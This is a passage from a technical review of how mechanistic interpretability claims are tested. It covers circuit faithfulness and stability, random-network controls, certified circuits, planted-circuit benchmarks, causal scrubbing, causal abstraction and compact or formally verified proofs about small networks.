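Another test compared the discovered circuits with random ones, built by adding random routes from input to output until the circuit reached a chosen size. A discovered circuit passes only if the test rejects the null hypothesis that it does not beat 90% of the random circuits. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30%. This is good evidence that the circuits are not arbitrary, but beating random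 circuits with 90% of the edges is less impressive than it sounds, because even a random circuit that large will usually lack something important. If each edge has a 90% chance of being included, the chance that all of a given set of 50 edges are included is only about 0.5%.

In all four cases, removing the discovered circuit did more damage than removing an equally large random circuit from the rest of the model. Shi and colleagues then removed larger and larger random circuits. For the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, removing the entire model did less damage than removing the discovered circuit alone, even though removing more should do more damage. This happened when they removed parts by substituting activity from an altered prompt, but not when they substituted zeros.

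This is probably because replacing all the activity is the same as running the model on the altered prompt, which contains neither "Mary" nor "John" and so favours neither name. Replacing only the circuit's activity mixes activity from two prompts, which could push the model towards the wrong name. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

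### Repeating the measurement

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, asked whether circuit-finding software would find the same circuit again. They began by patching each edge of GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average effect. With attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the average effect.

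Averaging over prompts reduces this problem. If the standard deviation equals the average effect, using 100 prompts reduces the uncertainty to a tenth of that effect. But edges near the cut-off can have almost equal scores, so even a small error can change which of them are included in the circuit.

The group then reran EAP-IG on changed data, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. The averages below come from their results for five combinations of these models with the indirect-object and greater-than tasks.

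| Change to the data | Average overlap between circuits | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Resample the same prompts | 0.43 | 38% |
| Generate new prompts of the same kind | 0.75 | 16% |
| Paraphrase the prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Two circuits of 100 edges with an overlap of 0.43 share about 60 edges. Resampling, which means drawing prompts at random from the existing set, with repeats, did much worse than new prompts. This is odd, because statisticians use resampling to imitate collecting new data. A resampled set leaves out about 37% of the original prompts, which explains some of the gap. It can't easily explain why the outputs of Llama's indirect-object circuits differed from the model's on 66% of prompts after resampling but on only 15% with new prompts. The two datasets probably differed in some other way, such as their size, so 0.43 may exaggerate how unstable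 the method is on a good dataset.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamplings. They also tested a third task, subject-verb agreement, which brings the number of combinations to eight. Only one of the eight meets the standard: GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, where every resampling gave the same circuit.

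Changing the settings could matter even more than changing the data. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned version of Llama, one combination of settings gave a 10-edge circuit that shared only three edges with the 28-edge circuit used for comparison. On the indirect-object task, two variants of the method gave circuits with an overlap of 0.07. But these two circuits had only 6 and 9 edges and disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts. They were poor explanations, so we can't learn much about good circuits from their instability.

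The results for GPT-2 small are more encouraging. Across 330 searches with different settings on the greater-than task, the software selected only 464 different edges in all, or 1.4% of the model's edges. Of these, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits and a handful in more than 80%. The software reliably narrowed the search to a small part of the model, but it did not settle on one circuit.

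All of these searches used attribution patching and its variants. Méloux and colleagues did not test other methods, but they expect similar trouble because those methods also average noisy scores and then apply a cut-off.

### Random networks as a control

A method can also give stable results when there is nothing to find. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

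*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux, Dirupo, Portet and Peyrard, proposes a similar control for neural networks. Researchers should run their whole method on copies of the network with random weights, then compare the scores:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual 5% threshold.

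The paper tries this on probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train to read some property from a network's activity. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive far better than guessing would, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly reset copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. Guessing was too weak a comparison because a random network still passes along much of the information in the words it receives, and a probe can use that information even though the network has learned nothing.

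There is less evidence about circuits. The paper reports no random-network tests of circuits in language models, and relies on the earlier exhaustive study of tiny networks, which found incompatible explanations even in random ones. Running the control on a language model would also require a different score, because a random model gives "Mary" and "John" nearly equal probability and the usual faithfulness formula would divide by a number close to zero. Researchers could instead measure how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the random network's.

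Beating a fully random network is also a weak test, as the paper acknowledges. It suggests alternatives, such as resetting one block of the network or using a partly trained version, and these can be more demanding. If researchers reset the layers that supposedly perform the computation and their method still returns an equally convincing circuit, the original circuit has little support.

### What a certified circuit guarantees

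One response to instability is to keep only the components that a method selects consistently. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) derive a mathematical guarantee from this idea. They delete each example from the dataset with probability p, run any discovery method on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the certified circuit if it appears in more than a fraction τ of the runs. They treat components that are neither consistently selected nor consistently excluded as undecided, and drop them.

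Suppose someone then changes r examples. This can affect a run only if at least one of the changed examples survives the deletion. The chance that all r are deleted is pʳ, so the component's share of the runs can fall by at most 1 − pʳ. It keeps a majority as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least ½, which gives the paper's formula:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

Anani and colleagues set p to 0.6 and τ to 0.95 for their main experiments on images. The formula then gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing a single example. With larger datasets, they could delete more examples per run and cover up to 59 changes.

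The theorem states that the decision about each certified component will stay the same, but the formula guarantees only that the component will still appear in a majority of runs. Suppose a method always selects an edge unless one particular example is present. Without that example, the edge appears in every run and is certified. Once the example is added, the edge appears only in the 60% of runs that happen to delete the example. That is a majority but below the 95% threshold, so a new certification would drop the edge.

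Even a perfect guarantee of this kind would cover only changes to the dataset, not changes to the discovery method, score or replacement rule. It also would not show that the circuit is faithful or what its parts compute. A method that returned the same ten heads for every dataset would be perfectly stable. Sheng and Fu's numerical tie-breaking rule produced agreement in much the same way.

Anani and colleagues also report large gains in accuracy, but the results for images are hard to interpret. They built a separate circuit for each class of object and tested it only on images of that class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100%. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the certified circuits scored 95%, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full network. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that networks tend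 to get wrong, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full network 7%, which means the circuits often weren't reproducing the network's behaviour.

In GPT-2 small, the full model, the ordinary circuits and the certified circuits all answered every standard prompt correctly, but the certified circuits were smaller. They used 13% of the model's edges on the indirect-object task, compared with 30% for the ordinary circuits, and 1% compared with 4% on the greater-than task. Anani and colleagues chose the best settings for each task, so these figures may be too favorable. Still, many of the edges that the ordinary method selected inconsistently were evidently unnecessary for answering correctly.

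### Circuits with known answers

None of these checks can show whether a method found the right edges, because nobody knows the right edges in an ordinary trained model. Researchers therefore test methods on models with a known circuit, such as those compiled by Tracr. For InterpBench, introduced in 2024, Gupta and colleagues instead trained models to do a task while training their parts to follow a chosen circuit. Interventions on parts of the circuit must have the effects that the circuit's algorithm predicts, and interventions on other parts of the model must have no effect.

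Mueller and colleagues' benchmark includes a model inspired by InterpBench, with a planted circuit for identifying indirect objects. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen edge in the circuit above a randomly chosen edge outside it. Random guessing scores about 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

For ordinary models, they used each method to produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and plotted faithfulness against size. One of their scores is the area between this curve and a faithfulness of 1, so 0 is best. These are some of the results on the indirect-object task:

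| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, averaging between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, averaging between internal activity | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

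Exact patching had the best score on GPT-2 small, but on the planted circuit it scored 0.28, worse than random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because it tests each edge separately and because it is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. The low score means that it tended to rank the circuit's edges below the others. Reversing its ranking would give 0.72, about as good as attribution patching, so its ranking did contain information about the circuit but put the edges in the wrong order.

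Even at the best score, 0.81, a circuit edge ranks on average below 19% of the edges outside the circuit. If there are 1,000 edges outside the circuit, about 190 rank above it, so most of the top 50 edges could still be outside the circuit.

The scores for ordinary models have a different weakness in that they depend mainly on large circuits. Sizes from 20% to 100% of the model's edges make up four-fifths of the area, while sizes below 1% make up a hundredth. A method whose circuits recovered nothing below 1% of the edges would lose only about 0.01 from its score. In GPT-2 small, 1% is about 325 edges, which is already more than most people could follow.

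In a shared task built on this benchmark, three teams entered eight new methods for finding circuits. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that all the submissions did well but there was no clear winner. One team resampled the data and dropped edges whose effect changed sign between samples. This matched or slightly improved on the best earlier scores on several tasks, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B it scored 0.45, compared with 0.09 for attribution patching (lower is better). Another team's method, which scores whole paths from input to output, scored 0.02 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5.

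A third team averaged the scores from several methods and did especially well on the benchmark's other measure, the area under the faithfulness curve. It scored 2.43 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. A circuit that matched the model at every size would score 1, so these circuits far overshot the model. This measure suits researchers who want to find the parts that help with a task, not those who want a circuit that reproduces the model. Arad and colleagues list no planted-circuit scores for any of the new methods, so we don't know whether these methods are better at finding the right edges.

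### Why planted circuits may be too easy

A method that does well on a planted circuit may still do badly on an ordinary model, because planted circuits are unusually tidy. A compiled model contains little besides what its program needs, whereas GPT-2 small has backup heads, heads that make the right answer less likely, and heads that do several jobs. Its training also did not reward keeping the components for different tasks separate. The compiled circuits passed Shi and colleagues' strict tests partly because their makers had built in the properties being tested.

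InterpBench gives discovery methods a similar advantage. It trains the model to be unaffected by interventions outside the circuit, and discovery methods search for edges where interventions do have an effect. An ordinary model may have no such clear boundary. Many edges have small effects, and the researcher's threshold determines which of them count. If several circuits can do the task, there may be no single right answer.

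People can also plant only algorithms they know how to write down, such as short, exact procedures for reversing a list or finding the name that occurs once. Recalling a fact or judging the tone of a letter may depend on thousands of small contributions that no short program describes, so a method that works well on planted algorithms could fail on these tasks.

Failure on a planted circuit is more informative than success. If a method can't find a clean circuit with enough data, there is little reason to trust it on a messier one. Benchmarks could make success more informative too if they gradually added backups, shared heads and many weak edges to the planted circuits and measured how quickly each method's errors increased.

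## How can a claim about each part's computation be tested?

The checks described so far mostly test whether parts of a network matter for a task or are enough to perform it. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also set out to test what information each part carries.

Researchers can test a claim about a computation by checking a prediction that depends on it. If a component registers only whether a number is above 3, replacing its activity on a 5 with its activity on an 8 should not change the network's answer. If a component holds the sum of two numbers, copying in its activity from a run with a different sum should change the answer by a known amount. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues developed at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, relies on the first kind of swap, and causal abstraction relies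 on the second.

### Causal scrubbing

To use Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a researcher draws one graph of the network's computation and a smaller graph of the proposed algorithm, then matches each node of the algorithm to a part of the network. The researcher has to state which value each part represents, but not how its activity encodes that value. The test has four steps:

1. Pick a random input as the reference and start at the network's output.
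2. For each component that feeds into the output and appears in the explanation, work out the value it should represent on the reference input. Pick another input at random that gives the same value, and use the component's activity on that input.
3. For the components that the explanation leaves out, use their activity on an unrelated random input.
4. Repeat this for whatever feeds into each component, all the way back to the input. Then average the network's loss over many reference inputs.

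The test makes all of these swaps at once, so a single prediction can combine activity from dozens of inputs. If the explanation is right, the loss should stay about the same. The usual score is the share of the loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

Here L_model is the network's normal loss, L_scrubbed is its loss after the swaps, and L_random is its loss when researchers shuffle the correct answers among the inputs.

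Suppose a network predicts the total of two dice by adding the outputs of two components, P and Q. P outputs the number on the first die, and Q outputs the number on the second. The network's average squared error is 0, and shuffling the answers raises it to 11.67. The table compares four explanations that all describe Q correctly but differ on what P computes.

| Proposed job for P | Throws that can replace a 5 | Average squared error | Loss recovered |
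|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the exact number | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| Registers high (4–6) or low (1–3) | 4, 5, 6 | 1.33 | 89% |
| Registers odd or even | 1, 3, 5 | 5.33 | 54% |
| None | Any | 5.83 | 50% |

An ordinary resample ablation of P gives only the last row, which shows that P matters. Scrubbing also distinguishes between the three proposed jobs. But P passes on the exact number, so the high-or-low explanation is wrong, and it still scores 89% because most of the variation between throws is the difference between high and low ones.

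### Induction heads and balanced brackets

The Redwood team applied the method to induction, the copying of earlier text, in a model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Suppose the text contains "Mr. Dursley" and later "Mrs. Durs". In the standard account, a first-layer head records at "ley" that the previous token was "urs". At the second "urs", an induction head in the second layer attends to "ley", because the record there matches the current token, and copies it. If so, the induction head's query should depend only on the current token, its key only on the previous-token head, and its value (the information it copies) only on the token it attends to.

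*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022) tested the standard account of two induction heads on web text ending in tokens after which induction often helps. Running the heads on an unrelated passage raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The researchers scored against this gap of 0.053 rather than against shuffled answers. The standard account recovered only 35% of the gap, so they revised it four times.

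| Explanation | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Include every first-layer head, but with its attention pattern from another passage | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also let queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also leave four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
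| Instead, treat three of those heads as attending only to the current token when forming queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The team preferred the last version even though it scored lower than the one before. Leaving four heads intact exempts them from the test without explaining what they do. Three of those heads tend to attend to earlier copies of the current token. In the first layer, a copy has the same representation as the token itself, so it matters little which one the head attends to. The last version includes this explanation and loses only five points.

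In every row, the joint score is close to the product of the three separate scores. For the standard account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36. Errors in different parts of an explanation therefore compound, and a low total can come from several claims that are each partly right. The standard account's weakest claim was about the queries. The results suggest that these heads match short runs of tokens rather than single tokens, and draw on more of the first layer than the account includes.

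The team also studied a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. A balanced string has as many opening brackets as closing ones, and no closing bracket comes before its partner. The first explanation, that heads 1.0 and 2.0 compare the two counts while head 2.1 checks the order, recovered 88% of the loss. The team then noticed that head 2.0 also rejected strings that began with a closing bracket. Adding this check to the explanation of heads 1.0 and 2.0 raised the score to 93%, although the original 88% had not clearly shown that anything was missing.

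The score fell when Redwood Research tried to explain how the heads get their information. It was 88% with an account of the inputs to heads 1.0 and 2.0, 84% with an account of the inputs to head 2.1, and 72% with both. The team concluded that the full explanation was subtly wrong in several ways.

Even the 72% score makes the explanation look better than it should. About 26% of the strings were balanced. A model that ignored its input and gave every string a 26% chance of being balanced would have a loss of about 0.57, compared with 1.22 for the scrubbed model. Since the score is measured against the loss from shuffling the answers, 4.30, this constant guess would score about 87%. A member of the team later pointed out that the scrubbed model did worse than a constant guess and said the team should have reported this. The team still considered the explanation meaningful, partly because the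 scrubbed model remains very confident, so each of its mistakes adds a lot to the loss.

### How a wrong explanation can pass

Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested causal scrubbing on small programs whose workings they knew. One program added four digits in a fixed order, and they wrote 24 explanations, one for each possible order. The correct explanation had no error. Swapping the first two digits rightly made no difference, since their sum is the same either way, and the error grew as an explanation got more of the order wrong. So the method can rank explanations sensibly, at least in a case this simple.

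They also found that errors can cancel. Another program added three digits and a final entry of either 1 or −1, but its answer was always 2 too high. A false explanation was that the program ignores the final entry. Under this explanation, the test can replace the final entry's contribution with one from another input. A quarter of the time this turns 1 into −1, which lowers the answer by 2 and corrects the program's mistake. A quarter of the time it turns −1 into 1 and doubles the mistake to 4. Otherwise nothing changes:

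average error = ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 2

This is the program's normal error, so the false explanation recovers 100% of the loss. Looking at individual inputs would reveal the problem. Squared error would also reveal it, since it rises from 4 to 6, but the explanation would still score about 96% because the final entry contributes so little to the total.

Vague explanations can pass too. If a program compares 1/a with 1/b for positive numbers, an explanation that it checks whether a is greater than b gets a perfect score, because the two rules always agree. "This part sorts the list" is correct whichever sorting method the part uses. One of the causal scrubbing authors replied that the test can distinguish sorting methods if the explanation includes their intermediate steps. That is true, so the score is informative only alongside a measure of how much the explanation specifies. At the extreme,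 an explanation in which every component needs all of its information allows no swaps that change anything, so it always scores 100%.

Adding detail to an explanation can also raise its score for the wrong reason. In the bracket study, one version of the explanation of head 2.1 recovered 77% of the loss. When the team split the head's input into several terms and sampled each from a different string, the score rose to 84%. The team didn't count this as an improvement, because mixing the strings had diluted signals that contradicted the explanation.

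The data also limit causal scrubbing. If two features always occur together in the dataset, causal scrubbing can't show which one a component detects. For some claims, there is nothing to swap in because no other input has the required value. The method also doesn't suit a component that represents a continuous quantity, because it requires exact matches. And if an explanation leaves out components that only reduce performance on the chosen prompts, such as the negative name movers, scrubbing them can improve the loss and hide the damage from other mistakes in the explanation.

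### What the authors made of the scores

"Causal Scrubbing" proposes handling cancelling errors by letting an adversary choose the most damaging permitted swaps. Scheurer and colleagues agreed that this worst-case test would catch their main examples, but noted that it would give less information about how wrong an explanation is. A commenter suggested comparing the scrubbed model's outputs directly with the original's. One of the authors replied that this would penalise an explanation for failing to reproduce random noise in the model, which people may not need to understand.

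They found it harder to say what counts as a good score. A few months after publication, one author regretted having thought they knew how to interpret the numbers. This author no longer knew whether the explanations were mostly right, with some minor factors missing, or basically wrong. The author proposed judging explanations by what people could do with them, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail.

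In a later retrospective, Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, still called the score by far the most reasonable one available. He described the main result as negative: the method had shown that existing explanations were unimpressive, which led the group to give up interpretability research a few months later. He also wrote that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of any model larger than a toy model. Another researcher replied that an explanation of how small models do modular arithmetic had held up quite well under the test.

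Understandably, few people adopted the method. It takes work to implement, can need computing time that grows exponentially with the size of the explanation, and tends to make explanations look bad. These drawbacks are not reasons to doubt a low score, but a high score needs more careful interpretation, since the dice and bracket examples show that a partial explanation can score well.

### Causal abstraction

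Causal abstraction is a general theory of when a simple model accurately simplifies a complicated one. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) use it in *Causal Abstraction* to define when an algorithm that people can understand faithfully describes a neural network. The main requirement is that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the matching change in the network.

Researchers use interchange interventions to test claims about what each part of a network computes. Suppose a network adds three digits, x, y and z, and the proposed algorithm first computes s = x + y and then adds z. The base input is (1, 2, 4), which sums to 7, and the source input is (5, 3, 1), which sums to 9. In the algorithm, setting s to its source value of 8 and leaving z at 4 gives 12. The researcher then copies the activity that supposedly holds s from the source run into the base run and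 checks whether the network also answers 12.

| What the copied activity really holds | Network's answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y | 12 |
| x alone | 11 |
| y + z | 5 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 7 |

Without the swap, the network gives the right total in all four cases. Causal scrubbing would test the same claim with a source such as (3, 0, 9), where x + y is also 3. If the claim is correct, the answer should stay at 7.

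One matching answer could be luck, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs:

interchange intervention accuracy = swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer / all swaps tested

The score for copying activity that does nothing depends on the task. In this example it would be 6.7%, because two random pairs of digits have the same sum that often. In a task with two possible answers, it would often be about 50%.

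The network may not have neurons that hold only s. Suppose one neuron holds s + 2z, another holds 2s − z, and the network computes its answer as (3 × first + second) / 5. The neurons hold 11 and 2 on the base input and 10 and 15 on the source. Copying only the first neuron from the source gives an answer of 6.4, and copying only the second gives 9.6. The combination (first + 2 × second) / 5 equals s. If the researcher copies that combination from the source and leaves the combination that equals z unchanged, the neurons become 16 and 12, and the answer is 12.

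Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and others introduced in 2023, learns such combinations from data. It multiplies a layer's activity by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the activity without stretching it. It then swaps the coordinates reserved for s, reverses the multiplication and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts the matrix to make the network's answers match the algorithm's, and researchers then measure how often they match on new pairs of inputs. Training can select any direction that produces the right answers, including directions the network doesn't normally use, which is the problem Makelov and colleagues raised.

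### When the map does the computing

The matrix restricts the search to linear combinations of neurons, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if researchers may use any reversible map, they can align a network perfectly with any algorithm under five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite strings of text can.
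- Two different inputs never produce the same activity in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activity that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each variable in the algorithm a neuron of its own and leave at least one spare in every layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

Sutter and colleagues think these conditions are reasonable for large networks. They prove that transformers almost certainly meet the second before training, if we ignore numerical rounding. The third can fail in theory, but earlier work suggests that language models can produce nearly all of their possible outputs. The fifth requires the algorithm to give the right answers too, so the theorem concerns competing algorithms that produce the same results.

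The proof works because the map can do the computing. Each input produces a distinct pattern of activity, so a complicated enough map can identify the input, calculate the algorithm's variable, and store it in one coordinate and the remaining information in the others. After a swap, the reverse map can turn the new combination into whatever activity makes the network give the required answer. In the example with three digits, it would receive the sum from (5, 3, 1) and the remaining information from (1, 2, 4), and return activity that leads to 12. This can work even if the network never computed x + y, and an equally complicated map could make the same network fit an algorithm that starts with y + z.

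The theorem shows only that such a map exists, not that anyone could find it with limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained non-linear maps on two tasks. In one, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of items were alike, meaning that the items matched in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. With an orthogonal matrix, accuracy fell considerably in the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer kept the two results in a usable form. With the non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent difference between layers depended on the choice of map. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on an untrained network, in the best of five attempts.

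Another algorithm for this task, which copies the first item and does everything else in one step, scored only about 50% with every kind of map. The theorem implies that a perfect map should exist for this algorithm too. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the maps they trained were too small to represent it, since the layers seem to contain the necessary information. So in practice, a non-linear map of limited size can't fit every algorithm.

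The other task, identifying indirect objects, used Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm uses a single variable to record whether the names follow the pattern "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to", and chooses the answer from it. Only the models with 160 million or more parameters had learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size. Alignment reached 100% on models with random weights, and for the two smallest models it was lower after training than before.

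The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. The accuracy of a non-linear map with eight layers was nearly perfect from the start, when the model's weights were still random. A linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

The theorem doesn't cover the untrained models, because they can't do the task. A plausible explanation for the 100% score on these models is that random weights preserve enough information about the sentence for the map to learn the task itself. If a method scores 100% even on random weights, its 100% score on the trained model is no evidence about what that model computes.

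### Restricting the map and changing the inputs

One response is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to believe that the network stores the relevant information linearly. On the indirect-object task, the linear map did distinguish the trained model from the untrained one. But its accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's own, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. The restriction could also hide a real variable, because some networks seem to store information non-linearly. This is less of a problem for variables such as the day of the week, which some language models represent as points on a circle. A circle lies in a plane, so a linear map can still swap the day if researchers reserve two coordinates for it.

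Another response is to test the map on inputs of a new kind. The non-linear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but failed when all the names were absent from training. A map that matched how the model stores the order of the names should work for any names the model can handle. This test should be routine, because it is easy to run and doesn't require assuming how the network stores information. Even so, a map that passes it could fail on a larger change, such as a different sentence structure.

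Researchers can also report how the accuracy rises with the complexity of the map. Sutter and colleagues compare this to an older debate about probes, since a powerful enough probe can learn a property that the network doesn't use. That debate produced several ways to limit or measure a probe's complexity, but no agreed rule for choosing among them. For alignment maps, a reasonable minimum is to also report the score on an untrained copy of the network, the control that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes.

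### Applying the tests to a name mover

Ablating head 9.9 in GPT-2 small can show that it helps the model choose "Mary". Causal scrubbing can test whether only the name matters, by replacing the head's output with its output from other sentences in which the right answer is "Mary". If the logit difference falls, the original output must contain other information that the model uses. An interchange intervention can test whether the output specifies the name, by copying it from a sentence in which the right answer is "Anna". The model should then become more likely to choose "Anna", although the other name movers will still promote "Mary". We would learn more about what the head contributes from either result than from the size of an ablation effect.

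But neither test can distinguish a part that copies names from one that copies whatever it attends to if every sentence in the dataset has a name as its answer. Rival algorithms can also pass on the same data, even without a non-linear map, as two formulas did in Méloux and colleagues' XOR networks.

Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing can disagree. Causal scrubbing always passes an explanation that says every component carries the whole input, but interchange interventions can reject it. If that explanation were right, copying a component's activity from a second input would change the network's answer to the one it gives for the second input. This won't happen if the component carries only part of the information. Causal scrubbing can catch some mistakes that interchange interventions miss, because it can feed different inputs to one component along different routes. Both tests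 compare only the network's final outputs, so both will accept a made-up role for a component that doesn't affect those outputs. Both also run on a sample of inputs, whereas a proof from the weights could cover every input in a chosen set.

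## Can the function of a network be proved from its weights?

A trained network is a fixed formula in which every number is known, so researchers can prove facts about it. For example, they can prove how accurate it is on a finite set of inputs by running it on all of them. But this requires no understanding of the network, and it soon takes far too much computation as the set grows. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses the length of the proof as a test of understanding. If researchers know how a network works, they should need far fewer steps to prove its accuracy.

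### Compact proofs

Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from the weights of any network of a given design, and a mathematical argument that this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network then gives a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. The length of the proof is the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, and its tightness is how close the minimum is to the true accuracy. If the explanation leaves out part of the network, the proof has to assume that this part lowers accuracy as much as possible. A wrong explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false, whereas in causal scrubbing a false explanation can score 100%.

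Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one attention head and no MLPs. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. If the numbers are 40, 39 and two much smaller ones, the head puts about 77% of its attention on 40 and most of the rest on 39.

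The brute-force proof checks all 64⁴ possible sequences, about 17 million. A shorter proof uses the fact that the head outputs a weighted average of what it copies from each number. For the sequence 12, 40, 7, 9, this means roughly that if the model is right on sequences that contain only 40, 9 and 12, and on those that contain only 40, 9 and 7, it must also be right on this one. So the proof only has to cover combinations of three numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Gross and colleagues call this proof cubic because the computation it requires grows with the cube of how many values each number can take, which is 64 here.

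The sub-cubic proofs also use the finding about size. A number far below the largest gets so little attention that its exact value hardly matters, so the proofs treat all such numbers as a group and assume the worst case for the group.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
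| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The averaging trick in the last row addresses a common reason that proofs guarantee less accuracy than they could. Suppose one part of a network contributes 0 when the largest number is even and 10 when it is odd, and another part does the reverse. The total is always 10, but a proof that takes the minimum of each part separately gets 0 + 0 = 0. The trick moves the predictable portion of the second part into the first before taking the minimum, and gets 10. In the last row, this doubled the guaranteed accuracy with essentially the same account of how the network works. The guarantee therefore also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof, and a low guarantee doesn't show that the explanation is wrong.

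Gross and colleagues found that proofs using more understanding of the network tended to be shorter. Proofs that assume attention depends only on a number's size gave tighter guarantees for networks in which the assumption was more accurate, but its accuracy explained at most 41% of the variation in tightness.

The main obstacle was that small errors accumulated. The head's attention depends on a product of several matrices, and a simple pattern approximates the whole product well. But computing the product takes a lot of computation, so a shorter proof has to approximate each matrix separately and assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. For example, a hundred errors of size 1 add up to 100 if they all have the same sign, but typically to only about 10 if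 their signs are random. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in a real network. They suggest that future work might settle for what typically happens instead of the worst case.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading any mechanistic explanation on accuracy and simplicity together, and other researchers have tried them on networks that learn group operations. The original study's proofs, however, led to no qualitatively new insights about the networks it examined, and the study found no way to shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying.

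### Proving that a circuit matches the network

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) proved instead that a circuit agrees with the full network. They joined the two into one larger network with a shared input. Then they used a verifier, a program that proves facts about networks, to show that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance on any image within a small distance of the chosen images. To find a circuit, they removed one component at a time and put it back if the proof failed.

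They compared these circuits with ones from the same search that had only been compared with the network on sample images.

| Images | Sample-tested circuits that passed the stricter test | Average size, sample-tested and proved | Average time to find a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 10 minutes |
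| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits pass by construction, and they are only slightly larger than the sample-tested ones. The sample-tested circuits took less than a second to find, but most stopped matching the network on some inputs close to the images they were tested on. Hadad and colleagues found a similar weakness in circuits chosen by ablation. When they let the replacement activity vary over a continuous range, only 38–58% of the circuits found with zero ablation still matched the network.

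They also distinguish four meanings of "minimal", using a toy network with two inputs, A and B. One component outputs B, two output A, two output A XOR B, and the last always outputs 0. The network XORs the six outputs together. The duplicates cancel, so it always outputs B.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the parts breaks the circuit | Every component except the last |
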